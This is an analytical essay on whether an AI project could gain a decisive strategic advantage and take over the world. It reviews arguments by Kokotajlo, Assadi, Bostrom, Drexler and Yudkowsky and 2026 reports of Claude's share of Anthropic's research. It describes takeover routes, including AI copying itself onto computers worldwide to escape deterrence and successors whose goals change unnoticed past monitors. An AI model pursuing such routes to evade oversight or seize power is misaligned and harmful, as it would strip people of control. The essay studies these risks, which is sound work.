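Many people who doubt that takeoff will be sudden also doubt that anyone will get a decisive advantage. They expect something like a faster Industrial Revolution, with many competitors trading and stealing technology. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that picture, with everything happening 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project would be able to take over the world.

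He began with an example from military history: the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it would take between three years and about four months, so a lead of that length might be enough to conquer the world.

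The comparison leaves out how long the leader has to use its advantage. A country that really was 30 years ahead would have had 30 years, while a modern leader might have a few months. That may be too short for a conquest unless factories and armies speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo also equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he assumed, it would be 5 to 50 years, and only part of that range reaches the 30 years he started from.

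Kokotajlo has a more convincing answer to the common objection that, to pull ahead of everyone, a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He replied that the project could use everything the others published and add its own secrets. Suppose 100 rivals each make 10 discoveries a year and publish half, while the leader makes 12 and publishes none. The rivals together make more than 80 times as many discoveries as the leader, but after five years the leader can use 2,560 discoveries, 60 of them secret, while each rival can use only 2,525.

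In this example the leader is ahead by just 1.4%. Kokotajlo expected the gap to widen quickly because projects that know more also discover more, but the model doesn't determine how quickly. It shows that a small project can be ahead of the world, but it doesn't show that such a project could conquer the world.

Kokotajlo expected leaks to be only slightly more common than today, since the people and institutions would be much the same. If leaks were slower relative to research, that would favour the leader. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. The weaker competitors could also pool their research and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than an ordinary trade embargo, because AI research relies on a few gifted people talking face to face. If they managed it, their coalition would be the new leader,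 and its victory might look more like a singleton formed by agreement than an imposed one.

### Britain and the bomb

Kokotajlo recalls that Britain, which led the Industrial Revolution, passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but that spies and businessmen smuggled blueprints and skilled workers past customs officers. He suggests that technology leaks far more from a whole economy than from an AI project.

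Assadi uses Britain to show how far one country can outgrow others. By his figures, industrialization raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and took it from a marginal political position to a leading one. He suggests that a similar acceleration might raise China's or the United States' share from about 15% to, say, 95%.

A similar acceleration would take it less far than that. Britain's output relative to the rest of the world's went from 1:99 to 15:85, which is about a 17-fold rise. The same rise would take a country from 15% to about 75%. Reaching 95% would require about a 108-fold rise. If the country's economy doubled every year and all the others doubled every two years, it would reach 75% in about eight years and 95% in over 13. Other countries would have plenty of time to copy its methods or form an alliance against it.

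But a bigger acceleration than Britain's is possible. Assadi explains that automation has not made human work worthless so far, partly because the jobs machines can't do become more valuable. If machines could do every job, the economy could put its output into building more machines, and growth might speed up until it reached physical limits. One country might then get far ahead, or several might speed up at nearly the same time.

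Even 95% of world output would not guarantee conquest. Assadi points out that a coalition with the other 5% could have a lot of influence if it had nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it much more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. Britain never conquered the other great powers in the nineteenth century, even though they had no nuclear weapons.

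*The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, compares the advantage from a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition did not try to take over the country. The essay also mentions an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped 99% of about 300 missiles, but the defence would have been a failure if the other three had carried nuclear warheads.

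Assadi thinks a leader that could stop every missile might conquer the world without being much richer than anyone else. A leader might also take over without a direct attack. Drexler observed that nuclear weapons can destroy but can't occupy or govern a country, while nanomachines and AI could infiltrate it and take control. Deterrence also works badly against an AI that has copied itself onto computers in every country, including the one threatening to retaliate. Whether a leader could take over therefore depends partly on the ratio and partly on weapons and defences that don't exist yet.

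### The evidence of 2026

By 2026 there was some evidence about the feedback that Yudkowsky had described. That September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's statement that Claude "led" 26% of this work. The figure had been below 1% in February, according to a more detailed Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

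"Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 pieces of work into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how the company did each kind of work, and separate Claude models rated how automated it was. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Because Claude models rated Claude's role, the exact percentage is uncertain, but only a very large rating error could explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

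Leading a quarter of the work does not by itself make research much faster. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, so the real gain could be larger. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic estimated AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

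This arithmetic partly supports both sides of the 2008 debate. While people still do part of the work, that part limits the overall speed, which fits Hanson's view. But most of the speedup comes as machines take over the last few per cent of the work, which is roughly the late, steep rise that Yudkowsky expected.

Progress outside the company has also been speeding up. The length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By that measure, a company six months ahead used to have AI that could complete tasks 1.8 times as long as its rivals' AI could, and now the figure is 2.8. That advantage would help a company win customers, but it is far less than conquest would take.

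A company also has to keep the benefit of faster research to itself. Suppose AI doubled the speed of research at one laboratory and did nothing for its rival. Within a year, a six-month lead would grow to 18 months' worth of the rival's progress. If both laboratories doubled their speed, the lead would shrink to three months on the calendar, though it would still represent the same amount of progress. Anthropic sells access to Claude, so its competitors can get some of the same help, but they can't use any model Anthropic keeps for itself.

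Models that anyone can download limit how far the rest of the world can fall behind. If the best downloadable model trailed the leader by eight months, and capability doubled every four months, the leader would be four times as capable as anyone with enough computers to run that model. If capability doubled every month, the leader would be 256 times as capable, so downloadable models protect against a dominant leader much better when progress is slow.

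Computers may matter more than secrets by then. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI improves itself without human help and only the supply of computing power limits the pace. A rival can steal an idea or a model but not a data centre, so the company with the most computers might keep pulling away for as long as it could pay for them. Data centres are also easy to find, so a government could seize them or an enemy could bomb them. Shulman wrote during the 2008 debate that he very much doubted any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a company in private hands. A company that could outgrow its competitors might therefore become part of a state before it outgrew the rest of the world, and the analysis would again have to account for the nuclear powers.

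### Rivals inside the winner

A decisive advantage removes outside rivals at one moment, but the winner then has to keep new ones from appearing. Drexler suggested that the leading force could destroy the records of how it made its first assemblers, but he called this a delaying tactic, because people who wanted power would eventually rediscover the method. These people would live in the winner's own territory, so the winner would have to stop them through internal control.

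The winner's own agents are the bigger problem. Bostrom thought an AI would be less vulnerable to betrayal from within than human conspirators. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the rest, then 35 of the 60 can exclude the other 25, and 20 of the 35 can exclude the other 15. Conspirators who foresee this may decide not to begin. A single AI with perfectly loyal parts would not face this risk, and could keep secrets better because it would have no unhappy employees to sell them. But according to the evolutionary objection, the parts would not stay loyal, so using Bostrom's argument against it requires a separate reason to expect loyalty.

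Yudkowsky mentioned the problem in passing in 2008. He listed reproduction among the conditions that others had emphasized, since successful competitors that divide and differentiate are more likely to produce a "clade", a branching family of descendants. An AI that won by running millions of copies of itself and designing a series of successors would already have divided many times.

Anthropic is far from dominant, but its figures give some idea of the scale. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026. A system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. Other monitors flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer. Most of the blocked actions may have been harmless mistakes. But if progress depended on billions of such decisions a day, people could review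 only a tiny share of them, and the leader would have to rely on AI to monitor the rest.

A fast takeoff makes it harder for an AI to preserve its goals across successors. Suppose an AI designs a new successor every month, and each one has a 1% chance of acquiring a change in its goals that nobody notices. After 12 successors the chance of at least one such change is about 11%, and after 100 it is about 63%. Anthropic's account of self-improving AI includes a similar worry, that rare cases of misalignment could build up, "growing more frequent but less understood".

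More testing between successors would lower the risk, but it takes time and so shrinks the lead. Resets and stored judges might keep a victor's goals stable, but they are easiest to use once the race is over, and the successors most likely to go wrong are the ones the leader builds in a hurry to win it. If one of those successors had changed without anyone noticing, the project would still have that change after it won, and might then choose its judges from among the changed copies.
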